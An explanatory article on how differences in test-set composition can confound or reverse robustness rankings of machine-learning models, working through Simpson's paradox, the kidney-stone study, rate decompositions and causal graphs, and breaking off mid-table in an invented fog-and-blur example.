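# Confounding and stratification in comparing model robustness under distribution shift

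## Robustness comparisons and confounding

Machine-learning models usually lose accuracy on data that differ from their training data. Researchers call a model more robust if it loses less. To compare robustness, they commonly score every model on one test set of familiar data and another of changed data, then compare the drops in accuracy. But the two test sets seldom differ in only one respect. The second may also contain harder questions, longer texts or blurrier photographs, and the drop in accuracy then reflects all of these differences. Statisticians call this confounding, and they have known for more than a century that it can reverse the result of a comparison.

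### Distribution shift

A distribution here is a source of examples together with how often it produces each kind. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines distribution shift as a difference between the training and test distributions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, still uses this definition, writing it as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$.

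WILDS is a collection of ten datasets, each with a shift of a sort that arises in real use. One of them concerns tumours. The input is a small patch, 96 pixels square, from a slide of lymph-node tissue, and the model has to decide whether the patch contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals, and the test patches come from outside the hospitals that supplied the training set. A standard model of the time reached 93.2% on fresh patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from elsewhere. Earlier work on similar data suggests that hospitals differ chiefly in how they stain the tissue. (Both figures are averages over several training runs, and they moved a good deal from run to run, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points.)

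The same collection includes a text dataset of Amazon product reviews, in which the model predicts a review's star rating, from one to five, from its text. The training reviews come from 5,008 customers and the test reviews from other customers, who may write and rate quite differently. Accuracy averaged 71.9%, but was 53.8% for the customer at the tenth percentile. This gap is between customers, so it does not measure how much accuracy the model lost in moving from the training customers to new ones.

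Many shifts are more ordinary than these. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a model that does well on everyday photographs may do much worse on images with noise, blur, weather effects or odd viewpoints, and on charts and screenshots.

A shift need not bring in anything new at all. Koh and colleagues treat the data as a mixture of domains (hospitals, say, or regions of the world) and write the training distribution as

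$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d,$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of examples within domain $d$ and $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is that domain's share. The test distribution has the same form with other shares. In what they call a subpopulation shift, every test domain already occurs in the training data and the shares alone change. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) pushes a change of shares to its limit on two text-classification datasets, SST-5 and TREC. Its test sets depart from the training proportions by degrees until, at the far end, they consist entirely of the class that is hardest for the models to predict. Each example in such a set could have come from the training distribution. There are simply far more of the hard ones.

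### What a claim of robustness asserts

The *original test set* is the benchmark that represents the reference distribution, and the *shifted test set* comes from a different distribution. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has several shifted companions. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses three of them. ImageNetV2 consists of newly collected photographs, ImageNet-C contains images with artificial corruptions, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because they are hard to classify. A loss of accuracy on ImageNet-A is therefore unlikely to be due to the novelty of the images alone.

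Researchers typically measure robustness by the fall in performance from one set to the other, as *ConceptScope* (2025) notes. With no adjustment of any kind, that fall is the *raw drop*:

$$\text{raw drop} = \text{accuracy on the original test set} - \text{accuracy on the shifted test set}.$$

For the tumour model it is 93.2 − 70.3 = 22.9 percentage points.

Calling model A more robust than model B can mean at least two things, which *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for trajectory prediction models, distinguishes as quality and stability. Quality compares a model's performance under shift with that of a naive baseline on the same benchmark. Stability compares it with the performance of the same kind of model when no shift is imposed. A model can do well on quality but poorly on stability if its performance drops sharply under shift but is still the best of the models compared. Quality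 is enough for someone who only wants the best score on the shifted set, but a comparison of raw drops concerns stability.

In such a comparison, anyone with the scores can check that A's raw drop is smaller than B's. It is an inference that A copes better with the shift itself, such as the unfamiliar stain or customer, and would presumably continue to do so on further examples from the same source. That inference can be wrong because a drop can have causes other than the shift the test set is named after.

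### Covariates, strata and mix

Koh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task in which a model must find the heads of wheat in overhead photographs of fields. The training fields are in Europe and the test fields are in North America. Farmers grow wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to detect. If the North American fields were denser, accuracy there would be low even for a model trained on North American fields, so the raw drop in accuracy would overstate the harm from the shift.

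"WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts" controls for differences in test difficulty by keeping the test data fixed and varying the training data. Where possible, it compares the ordinary model with a second model whose training data included examples from the test distribution. On wheat, the second model scored 63.3% and the ordinary model 49.6%. Both were tested on North American fields, so harder fields cannot explain the 13.7-point gap. The 22.9-point gap for tumours comes from testing one model on two different sets of patches, so part of it might reflect patches that are harder for any model.

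However, this remedy requires retraining and many labelled examples from the shifted distribution. A researcher comparing finished models, perhaps from several companies, can seldom retrain them or collect enough examples. The remaining option is to examine the composition of the two test sets.

A *covariate* is a measurable property of a test example, such as difficulty, length, image quality or wheat density. *Covariate shift* has a narrower meaning. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine images and text, uses the term for a change in the distribution of images that leaves the relation between image and label unchanged. The foundation-model survey lists it alongside label shift, in which the labels become more or less common, and concept shift, in which the relation between input and label changes. A covariate, as defined above, can differ between two test sets under any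 of these three shifts.

A *stratum* is a group of test examples that share a value, or a range of values, of a covariate: all the short questions, for instance. The *mix* of a test set is the list of shares that fall in each stratum. If stratum $s$ has share $w_s$ and a model's accuracy within it is $a_s$, the model's accuracy on the whole set is the weighted average

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_s w_s a_s.$$

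The *within-stratum drop* is the same subtraction for a single stratum, $a_s$ on the original set minus $a_s$ on the shifted set. A raw drop does not distinguish between a fall in the accuracies $a_s$ and a shift in the weights $w_s$ toward the strata where the model does badly, since by the formula either alone can lower the total.

Confounding matters more when accuracy varies more between strata, and accuracy can vary widely with difficulty. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) sorts 339 exam questions into tiers by how hard a nationwide cohort of human candidates found them. The accuracy of reasoning models differed by 25 percentage points or more between tiers. Across five runs of the same model on the whole set, the median standard deviation of accuracy was 1.4 points. A moderate change in the share of hard questions could therefore easily affect accuracy more than random variation between runs does.

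### Confounding and Simpson's paradox

In any field, a comparison of two groups on some outcome can mislead if a third variable affects the outcome and also differs between the groups. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives the example of income, which influences both what people eat and how much they exercise. People who exercise little may therefore also eat badly, although neither habit causes the other. Income is a confounder, and the apparent link between diet and exercise disappears among people of the same income.

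Confounding can also hide or reverse a real difference. The standard illustration comes from a medical study. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared the success and cost of treatments for kidney stones. These included open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a newer, less invasive operation through a small puncture in the skin. The study counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 millimetres. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients and percutaneous nephrolithotomy in 289 of 350. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy also cost about half as much, so it looked like the better choice.

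The picture changes once the patients are in two strata by the size of the stone:

| Stone diameter | Open surgery | Puncture operation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

(Glymour's table has 235 where this one has 234, but only 234 adds up to the total of 289.) Open surgery did better on both small and large stones but worse overall, because doctors tended to choose the newer, gentler operation for small stones, which are easier to clear. Large stones made up 75% of the open-surgery cases and only 23% of the others, so the two overall success rates are averages over very different mixes of stone sizes.

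One can check this by applying open surgery's success rates for each stone size to the puncture group's mix of 270 small stones and 80 large ones. With that mix, open surgery would have succeeded in about 88.5% of cases, against 82.6% for the puncture operation, so the reversal disappears.

The reversal required two conditions. First, stone size had to strongly affect the success rate. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* calculates a difference of 16 percentage points between small and large stones, compared with 5 between the two operations. Second, the two operations had to treat very different mixes of small and large stones. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, describe the same conditions in general terms as an overlooked confounder and its unequal allocation between the groups.

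Julious and Mullee (1994), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, presented the kidney-stone figures as a case of the paradox. They regarded the paradox as the extreme form of confounding, in which "this third factor reverses the effect first observed" (quoted in Charig's 1995 letter of reply, of the same title).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) credits the discovery of the paradox to Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. The name comes from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, which describes an imaginary treatment that helps both men (8 of 13 recover, against 4 of 7 without it) and women (12 of 27, against 2 of 5). In the whole population, half recover with or without the treatment, so the benefit disappears but does not become harm. The precise term for a comparison that points one way in every stratum and the other way in the total, as with the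 kidney stones, is a *Simpson reversal*.

According to a theorem reported in the encyclopedia, a reversal cannot happen if the covariate is unrelated to group membership, meaning that both groups have the same mix. It also cannot happen if the worst stratum of one group beats the best stratum of the other, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it. In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, the chance of a reversal in a random table was at most 3%. As the encyclopedia notes, this is only partly reassuring, since real data are not random tables and an analyst can usually divide them in many ways. The first caveat clearly applies to a benchmark whose makers set out to collect hard examples.

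The arithmetic also doesn't determine whether to act on the figures for the strata or the total. In the kidney stone example, that decision depends on knowing how doctors chose the operation. Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011), in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled*, argue that the apparent paradox disappears once analysts use their knowledge of the subject to guide the analysis, and that errors arise when people treat the problem as purely statistical.

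### The two test sets as the groups

In a robustness comparison, the groups are the original and shifted test sets, and the outcome is whether the model answers correctly. A covariate such as difficulty can confound the comparison just as stone size did, because it affects accuracy and may well be distributed differently in the two sets.

When we ask which of two models is more robust, the main quantity of interest is B's drop minus A's drop. Unlike the two kidney stone operations, which had different patients, models A and B are evaluated on the same two test sets. Sharing the test sets does not by itself make the comparison safe. The effect of the harder mix cancels in the subtraction, leaving the ranking unchanged, if it lowers every model's score by the same number of points, but the effect can differ between models.

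Models can differ in how much accuracy they lose on hard, long or blurred examples. If B is much weaker on hard examples than on easy ones while A is nearly as good on both, a shifted test set with more hard examples will lower B's accuracy more than A's, even if the shift doesn't change either model's accuracy within each difficulty level. B can even have the smaller drop in every stratum and still have the larger raw drop. So when A loses less accuracy than B on a shifted test set, A may withstand the shift better, or the shifted set may contain more of the examples on which B was already weak.

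## How a difference in test-set mix reverses a robustness ranking

Simple algebra separates the part of a raw drop that arises within strata from the part that comes from the change in mix, and shows when a change in mix can put the wrong model ahead.

### Splitting the raw drop

Let $z$ stand for a stratum, such as the hard questions. A share $p(z)$ of the original test set falls in that stratum, and a share $q(z)$ of the shifted one. For a single model, write $a(z)$ for its accuracy in the stratum on the original set and $b(z)$ for its accuracy there on the shifted set. Each total is a weighted average, so

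$$\text{raw drop} = \sum_z p(z)\,a(z) - \sum_z q(z)\,b(z).$$

Now subtract and add $\sum_z q(z)a(z)$, which is the accuracy the model would have if the mix changed but the model did exactly as well as before on each kind of example. Rearranging gives

$$\text{raw drop} = \underbrace{\sum_z q(z)\,[a(z)-b(z)]}_{\text{within-stratum part}} + \underbrace{\sum_z [p(z)-q(z)]\,a(z)}_{\text{composition effect}}.$$

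The within-stratum part is the average of the within-stratum drops, weighted by the shifted mix. It is zero if the model's accuracy does not change within any stratum. The *composition effect* is zero if the two sets have the same mix.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses the same quantity in terms of risk, meaning a model's expected loss. The effect of a changed mix depends on how far the shares move, how much the risks differ between groups, and whether the movement is toward the riskier groups. With only two strata, all of this fits in one product:

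$$\text{composition effect} = [q(\text{hard}) - p(\text{hard})] \times [a(\text{easy}) - a(\text{hard})].$$

The change in the share of hard questions is the same for every model that takes both tests. The gap between easy and hard questions belongs to the model, and so two models can have quite different composition effects on identical test sets. Subtracting A's raw drop from B's makes this explicit:

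$$\text{drop}_B - \text{drop}_A = \sum_z q(z)\,[d_B(z) - d_A(z)] + \sum_z [p(z)-q(z)]\,[a_B(z) - a_A(z)],$$

where $d(z) = a(z) - b(z)$ is the within-stratum drop. The last sum vanishes if B leads A by the same number of points in every stratum. (With three or more strata it can also vanish by luck, when positive and negative terms happen to cancel.)

### A worked reversal

Suppose that 90% of the original test set is easy and 10% hard, while the shifted set is 40% easy and 60% hard. Two invented models have the following accuracies, in per cent:

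| Stratum | Share, original | Share, shifted | A, original | A, shifted | A's drop | B, original | B, shifted | B's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 40% | 80 | 74 | 6 | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 76 | 70 | 6 | 55 | 52 | 3 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 79.6 | 71.6 | 8.0 | 91.0 | 68.0 | 23.0 |

A loses 6 points on easy questions and 6 on hard ones, while B loses only 3 on each, so B is more robust at both difficulty levels. Overall, though, A loses 8 points and B loses 23, so comparing raw drops makes A look much more robust, which is a full Simpson reversal.

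The share of hard questions rises by 50 percentage points. B is 40 points worse on hard questions than on easy ones, so the composition effect accounts for 0.5 × 40 = 20 points of its 23-point drop. The remaining 3 points are its within-stratum part. A is only 4 points worse on hard questions, so its composition effect is 2 points. Its within-stratum part is 6 points.

A much smaller change in mix can also reverse the ranking. B's advantage within the strata is 3 points, and B's easy–hard gap exceeds A's by 36, so the raw drops are equal when the share of hard questions rises by 3/36, or about 8.3 percentage points, from 10% to a little over 18%. Any larger rise reverses the ranking. B's 40-point gap between easy and hard questions is wide. If it were 25 points, the smallest difference that KCSAT-ML found between tiers of exam questions, the share of hard questions would have to rise by about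 14 points, which is still a small change for a test set whose makers looked for difficult material.

B's advantage depends on measuring the change in percentage points. On easy questions, B's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, a 60% increase, while A's rises from 20% to 26%, a 30% increase. If robustness is measured by the relative growth in errors, A held up better on easy questions and B on hard ones. The strata then disagree, so there is no shared ranking for the total to reverse. A claim of reversal should therefore specify the scale as well as the covariate.

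### The same decomposition in demography and economics

Demographers met this problem when they compared death rates. A country with many old people may have a high death rate even if its people are healthy for their age. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two rates into a part due to the groups' composition and a part due to their rates at each age. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, neither of whom cited Kitagawa, separately published a similar method for wage gaps, based on linear regression.

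Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, showed that the two methods give the same result when the outcome is binary, the covariates are categorical and the regression is an ordinary linear one. A stratified robustness comparison meets the two conditions on the data, because each answer is right or wrong and each example falls in one stratum. Oaxaca and Sierminska also point out that Kitagawa's method needs only the rates and shares, not the individual records. So anyone can split a published raw drop if the paper includes the accuracy and number of examples for each stratum of both test sets.

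The split is not unique, however. The formula above weights the within-stratum drops by the shifted mix. One can equally well use the original mix:

$$\text{raw drop} = \sum_z p(z)\,[a(z)-b(z)] + \sum_z [p(z)-q(z)]\,b(z).$$

Kitagawa's two-part version weights the difference in rates by the average of the two mixes, and the difference in composition by the average of the two rates. Her three-part version adds a separate term for the interaction between rates and composition. In the worked example, every choice gives the same answer (6 and 2 points for A, 3 and 20 for B) because each model loses the same amount on easy and hard questions. When the drops vary between strata, the answer can depend on the choice.

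The choice of reference group can even change the sign of a component. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) compares the hospital mortality of men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference group, they contributed −0.7 points, which would suggest that they slightly favoured men, but this figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

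They repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets, though the change was significant at the 5% level in only 2. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tabular data, there were 76 sign changes, 19 of them significant. These results show that the problem occurs in real data and that using a more flexible model does not prevent it, but they are poor evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere, because all the subsets came from one collection of patients. The paper recommends reporting both versions, which takes almost no extra work when the covariate has only a few strata.

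If model B has a smaller drop than model A in every stratum, B's average drop is smaller under any set of weights, as long as both models get the same weights. The choice of weights can change the size of B's advantage but not its direction. If each model has the smaller drop in some strata, the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose A loses 2 points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, while B loses 5 on each. With the original mix of 90% easy questions, A's average within-stratum drop is 2.8 points and B's is 5, so A looks more robust. With the shifted mix, A's average is 6.8 points and B's is still 5, so B looks more robust. Which mix is right depends on the population of examples the claim is about.

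When researchers adjust for several covariates at once, such as difficulty, length and topic, the strata soon become too small to use. They may instead fit a flexible model and divide its predictions among the covariates, but this can misattribute the difference in outcomes. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimal test for any such method. If outcomes depend on the covariates in exactly the same way in both populations, the method should attribute nothing to a change in that dependence. Two common tools, functional ANOVA and accumulated local effects, fail this test. The two-part formula passes because its within-stratum part is zero whenever $a(z) = b(z)$ in every stratum.

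In their simplest counterexample, the outcome equals $x_1 + x_2$ in both populations, but the average of $x_1$ is higher by $\mu$ in one of them. Functional ANOVA defines each covariate's contribution relative to that covariate's average, so the contribution of $x_1$ appears to change by $-\mu$, even though the rule linking covariates to outcome is the same. In a robustness study, this kind of error would make a change in mix look like damage from the shift.

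### Why one shared test set cannot produce a Simpson reversal

Models A and B both answer every question in the worked example, and the ranking of their drops is still reversed. On a single test set this could not happen to their accuracies. Suppose that both models answer the same examples, with a share $w(z)$ in each stratum, and write $\alpha_A(z)$ and $\alpha_B(z)$ for their accuracies there. Then

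$$\text{accuracy}_A - \text{accuracy}_B = \sum_z w(z)\,[\alpha_A(z) - \alpha_B(z)].$$

If A is ahead in every stratum, every bracket is positive. The weights $w(z)$ are never negative and add up to one, so the sum is also positive and A is ahead in the total. This proof works because both models have the same weights.

Statisticians call a design row-uniform when the ratio between the sizes of the two groups is the same in every subpopulation. Two models evaluated on a shared test set meet this condition because the ratio is always one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Good and Mittal's theorem that, under row uniformity, the overall difference between two success rates must lie between the smallest and largest differences among the strata. If A leads by 2 points on easy questions and 9 on hard ones, its overall lead must be between 2 and 9 points.

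The theorem doesn't extend to the odds ratio, which divides one model's right answers per wrong answer by the other's. Suppose models A and B take the same test, which is half easy and half hard. A scores 90% on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, while B scores 50% and 10%. A's odds of a right answer are 9 times B's in each half. Overall, A scores 70% and B scores 30%, so A still leads, but the odds ratio is only about 5.4. The overall ratio is smaller than the ratio in either half even though there is no confounding, so a discrepancy like this is not evidence that the test-set mix has distorted the comparison.

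The ranking by raw drop can reverse because each raw drop is a difference between two averages with different weights, $p(z)$ on the original set and $q(z)$ on the shifted one. If the two mixes were equal, the proof above would apply to drops just as it does to accuracies, and a model with the smaller drop in every stratum would have the smaller raw drop. A Simpson reversal therefore requires either two sets that differ in mix or a different selection of examples for each model. A reversal reported on a leaderboard where every model answered the same questions is probably not a Simpson reversal.

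### Crossing

In the worked example, A scores 71.6% on the shifted test set and B scores 68.0%. B leads if the set has the original mix of 90% easy and 10% hard examples and each model keeps its accuracy on the shifted easy and hard examples. A's standardised accuracy is then 73.6% and B's is 88.0%.

On the shifted set, B is better at easy questions (92% against 74%) and A is better at hard ones (70% against 52%). This is not the same paradox, because neither model wins both strata, so there is no consistent result for the total to reverse. When each model wins a different stratum, the two models *cross*, and the overall winner depends on the mix. Here they tie when half of the questions are hard, and A leads when more than half are.

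After a Simpson reversal in drops, any common mix puts the same model ahead, so a researcher can report that one model withstands the shift better in every subgroup. After a crossing, each overall ranking is correct for its own mix, and a ranking that doesn't specify the mix is incomplete. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) makes much the same distinction within Simpson's paradox. It separates cases caused by an imbalance in a confounder, where the subgroups agree with one another but not with the total, from cases caused by heterogeneous effects, where the subgroups disagree with one another.

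Neither pattern implies the other. If model A's accuracies in the table were all 26 points lower, it would score 54% and 50% on the original set and 48% and 44% on the shifted one. B would then be more accurate on both kinds of question in both test sets, and it would still have the smaller drop in each stratum. Yet the raw drops would remain 8 points for A and 23 for B, so A would still look more robust by that measure.

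The name "Simpson's paradox" now covers both patterns. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses it in a study of bias spillover, the possibility that training a language model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The overall results showed no spillover, but separating the questions by context revealed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. An average can hide a loss like this, which is confined to some contexts, but a full reversal requires a loss in every context and a gain overall.

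The pattern a researcher finds can also depend on which outcomes the data include. *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (Mazaheri, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a treatment for a disease. Among mild cases, 1 of 1 treated patients and 7 of 10 untreated patients improve. Among severe cases, 3 of 10 treated and 0 of 1 untreated patients do. Treatment is better in both strata but worse in total (4 of 11 against 7 of 11), a textbook reversal. If the two strata are weighted equally in each group, the improvement rate is 30 percentage points higher with treatment.

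Then they add 99 treated mild cases and 99 untreated severe cases with a third outcome, which the first table had left out. Among mild cases, 1 in 100 treated patients now improve, compared with 7 in 10 untreated patients. Treatment still does better among severe cases, where 3 in 10 treated patients improve and 0 in 100 untreated patients do. The treatment effect now has opposite signs in the two strata, and the equally weighted average is 19.5 points against treatment. The arithmetic of the original adjustment was correct, but its result had the wrong sign because the data were missing an outcome. The counts are invented, but a test set that excludes some kinds of answer could lead to the same mistake.

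Crossing is well documented in real models. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) used a benchmark that tests whether language models follow formatting instructions. It sorted the questions into three equal groups (easy, hard and expert) by how well a class of language models did on them, and two models changed places from one level to another. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of the pairs of models it compared reversed their order between science questions and questions on art and sports. Changing the proportions of those subjects could therefore change a good part of the ranking, even if the models stayed the same.

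The clearest example for robustness itself comes from slightly earlier image models. CLIP models train on images paired with captions and can then classify photographs without further training on the task. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested 51 CLIP models, 32 fine-tuned versions and 127 conventional image classifiers. The CLIP models had trained on either LAION, a public collection of image–text pairs, or WIT, the collection OpenAI assembled for the original CLIP.

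The test images came from ImageNet-X, which labels the photographs in ImageNet's validation set by factors such as pose, background and shape. Tu and colleagues adapted *effective robustness*, the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds the accuracy predicted from its baseline accuracy and a reference group of models. They asked whether a model was more accurate on photographs with a given factor than its overall accuracy on ImageNet-X would predict.

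By this measure, LAION-trained models were more robust on shape, and WIT-trained models were more robust on background and pose. Results were mixed for objects that appeared larger than usual. LAION-trained models followed the same trend whether they were trained on the 80-million, 400-million or 2-billion version of LAION, so the amount of data doesn't seem to explain these differences.

A shifted test set full of unusual poses would therefore tend to make the WIT models look more robust, and one full of unusual shapes would tend to do the same for the LAION models. A researcher who used either set without describing what it contained could report an advantage for one source of training data that results on the other set would contradict. An extended version of the study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, found the same pattern with 84 CLIP models, but it is not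 an independent replication because many of these models were also in the first study. Both studies measured performance on subsets of one test set, so their results are evidence of crossing, not of a Simpson reversal in drops between two sets.

### Is there a published full reversal?

No published comparison appears to show a full reversal, in which one model loses less accuracy than another in every stratum but more in total. The case for taking this possibility seriously rests on arithmetic. Researchers have documented a milder effect, in which gaps shrink or vanish once the test sets are comparable.

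Full reversals occur in other fields, and not only in small medical studies. The encyclopedia cites early Covid-19 data in which the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. The two countries correspond to two test sets with different mixes. A robustness reversal requires more, because it involves four averages instead of two and the models must also differ in how steeply their accuracy falls with the covariate. That may be one reason clean examples are hard to find. Another is probably that few papers publish accuracy by stratum for both test sets, which readers would need to spot a reversal.

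*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) gives an instructive example of a shrinking gap. Pre-training means training a model on a large general collection before adapting it to a specific task. The researchers proposed that pre-training helps with examples unlike anything in the reference data but does little for examples the reference data already cover. To test this, they trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from images in three shifted sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R. They then split each shifted set into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet and images that could not.

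Pre-trained models had little effective robustness on the familiar-looking images but could have a lot on the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images were also typically harder, which might have explained the difference, because 4 points of effective robustness mean less when a shift lowers accuracy by 25 points than when it lowers it by 5. To control for difficulty, the study scored each image by the fraction of 77 baseline models that got it wrong, then reweighted the unfamiliar images so that their difficulty matched that of the familiar ones.

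After the adjustment for difficulty, pre-training's advantage on unfamiliar images was smaller, so part of it had come from those images being harder or easier. It was still substantially larger than the advantage on familiar images, and it remained very high on ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R. The original conclusion still held, which is some reassurance that differences in mix do not explain everything. However, the familiar groups were small. ImageNet Sketch had 162 familiar images and 50,727 unfamiliar ones, so its target distribution of difficulty came from very few images. The comparison was also between two groups of images for the same family of models, so it could not have revealed a reversal between two models' within-stratum drops.

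The closest thing to a reversal is the breakdown of a trend across many models. On most benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the original test set also have higher accuracy on the shifted one. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this trend can be an artefact of pooling dissimilar examples. The paper's method, OODSelect, finds coherent subsets of the shifted data in which the trend breaks down. Because OODSelect searches for such subsets, we can't infer from its success how often a researcher who chose the strata in advance would find one.

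## Which covariates to adjust for

In the worked example, model B looks less robust than A overall but more robust within each level of difficulty. Splitting the same questions by another covariate might give a different result again. To choose between these results, an analyst needs a reason from outside them.

### The argument for adjustment

The case for adjusting has three premises:

1. The claim concerns how a model responds to a particular shift, such as a move to new hospitals.
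2. The covariate differs between the two test sets for reasons foreign to that shift.
3. The covariate affects the two models' accuracy unequally.

If all three are true, part of the difference between the raw drops is unrelated to the shift, so a fair comparison has to hold the covariate fixed.

A researcher can test whether the covariate affects the models unequally by comparing each model's accuracy on easy and hard questions within the original test set. If both models lose the same number of points on hard questions, adjusting both to the shifted test set's mix of easy and hard questions does not change their ranking.

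Whether the covariate differs for reasons unrelated to the shift depends on how the test sets were built. The clearest case is random assignment. One WILDS dataset consists of photographs from many camera traps, and the cameras were split at random between training and test, so Koh and colleagues treat the two sets as about equally difficult. If the test photographs turned out darker, the difference would be due to chance. Few shifted test sets are built this way. Researchers usually collect them later, in another place or with hard examples in mind, and it may take some investigation to find out why the difficulty changed.

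The premise about the claim is a different kind of premise, because researchers choose what to claim. Much of the disagreement about which covariates to adjust for is probably about what to claim.

### The case for the raw result

Suppose a company is choosing between the two models, and 60% of its users' questions will be hard, as in the shifted test set. A is the better choice because it is more accurate on that mix, even though B would be more accurate on an easier one.

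A more principled version of this objection is that a change in the mix of easy and hard questions is itself a distribution shift. B's weakness on hard questions is real, and arguably the kind that a robustness test should expose. Adjusting for difficulty removes the penalty for that weakness, so if every benchmark adjusted this way, developers would have less reason to fix it.

All this is correct if the shifted test set has the same mix as the deployment. A set of photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them probably matches no user's mix. The objection also supports comparing accuracies rather than raw drops. A model with a smaller raw drop can still be less accurate at every level of difficulty, and then no company should prefer it.

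So the two sides want different quantities. Let $m(z)$ be the share of stratum $z$ in the population that the claim is about. As before, $b(z)$ is a model's accuracy on the shifted set and $d(z)$ its within-stratum drop. Someone choosing a model to use wants

$$\text{deployment difference} = \sum_z m(z)\,[b_A(z) - b_B(z)],$$

while someone asking which model withstands the shift better wants

$$\text{response difference} = \sum_z m(z)\,[d_B(z) - d_A(z)].$$

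Positive values of either difference favour A. With the shifted mix, the deployment difference is +3.6 points, so A is the better model to use on those questions. B loses less to the shift, as the response difference of −3 points shows.

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) argues that researchers must specify the effect of interest and the causal structure before they can ask which control variables to use in a regression. It adds that, under some weighting schemes, changing the controls also changes the population to which the estimated effect applies.

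### Confounders and mediators

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, uses such graphs to show why identical data can call for opposite treatment. In his example a drug appears to help in the total and harm in each stratum, or the reverse. If the strata are men and women, gender may influence both who takes the drug and who recovers:

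$$\text{treatment} \leftarrow \text{gender} \rightarrow \text{recovery}.$$

Gender is then a confounder, and the separate figures are right. If the strata are instead high and low blood pressure after treatment, the drug may work partly by changing blood pressure:

$$\text{treatment} \rightarrow \text{blood pressure} \rightarrow \text{recovery}.$$

Blood pressure is a *mediator*, a variable through which the cause acts, so the pooled comparison is the right one. With an arrow from treatment to recovery added, the two graphs can generate the same datasets, so no statistical test on these three variables can tell an analyst which graph is true.

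Under Pearl's back-door criterion, adjusting for a single covariate is enough if the treatment does not affect it and it blocks every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Such paths carry association that is not part of the treatment's effect. Choosing covariates by timing alone is a poor substitute for this criterion. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against controlling for variables that arise after treatment, but also shows that controlling for some earlier ones creates bias.

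The bias arises with a *collider*, a common effect of two variables. Two coin tosses are independent, but among the cases where at least one coin landed tails, learning that the first was heads tells you that the second was tails. (A difficulty score based on the compared models' own errors carries a similar risk, since it is an effect of the outcome.)

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) recommends drawing the domain, such as the hospital that supplied the images, as a variable with no causes in the causal graph. Every difference between domains is then an effect of the domain, and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) accordingly relates covariate shift to mediation. On this reading, a difference in difficulty between test sets is one way the domain lowers accuracy, so there is no confounding to adjust for.

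To treat difficulty as a confounder, one has to separate the shift in the claim from everything else that distinguishes the test sets:

$$\text{named shift} \leftarrow \text{test set} \rightarrow \text{difficulty} \rightarrow \text{correct answer}.$$

Adjusting for difficulty blocks this path, but not the separate path opened by any other foreign difference between the sets.

### Blur and fog

Suppose that the claim is about fog, and that the researcher has photographs taken in clear weather and in fog. Fog blurs images, so the graph is

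$$\text{fog} \rightarrow \text{blur} \rightarrow \text{correct answer}.$$

In this invented example, fog does no other harm, and each model is equally accurate on equally blurred images in both kinds of weather. In the clear-weather set 10% of the images are blurred, and in the fog set 80%. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Model | Sharp images | Blurred images | Clear-weather set | Fog set | Raw drop |
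|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 86 | 58 | 28 |
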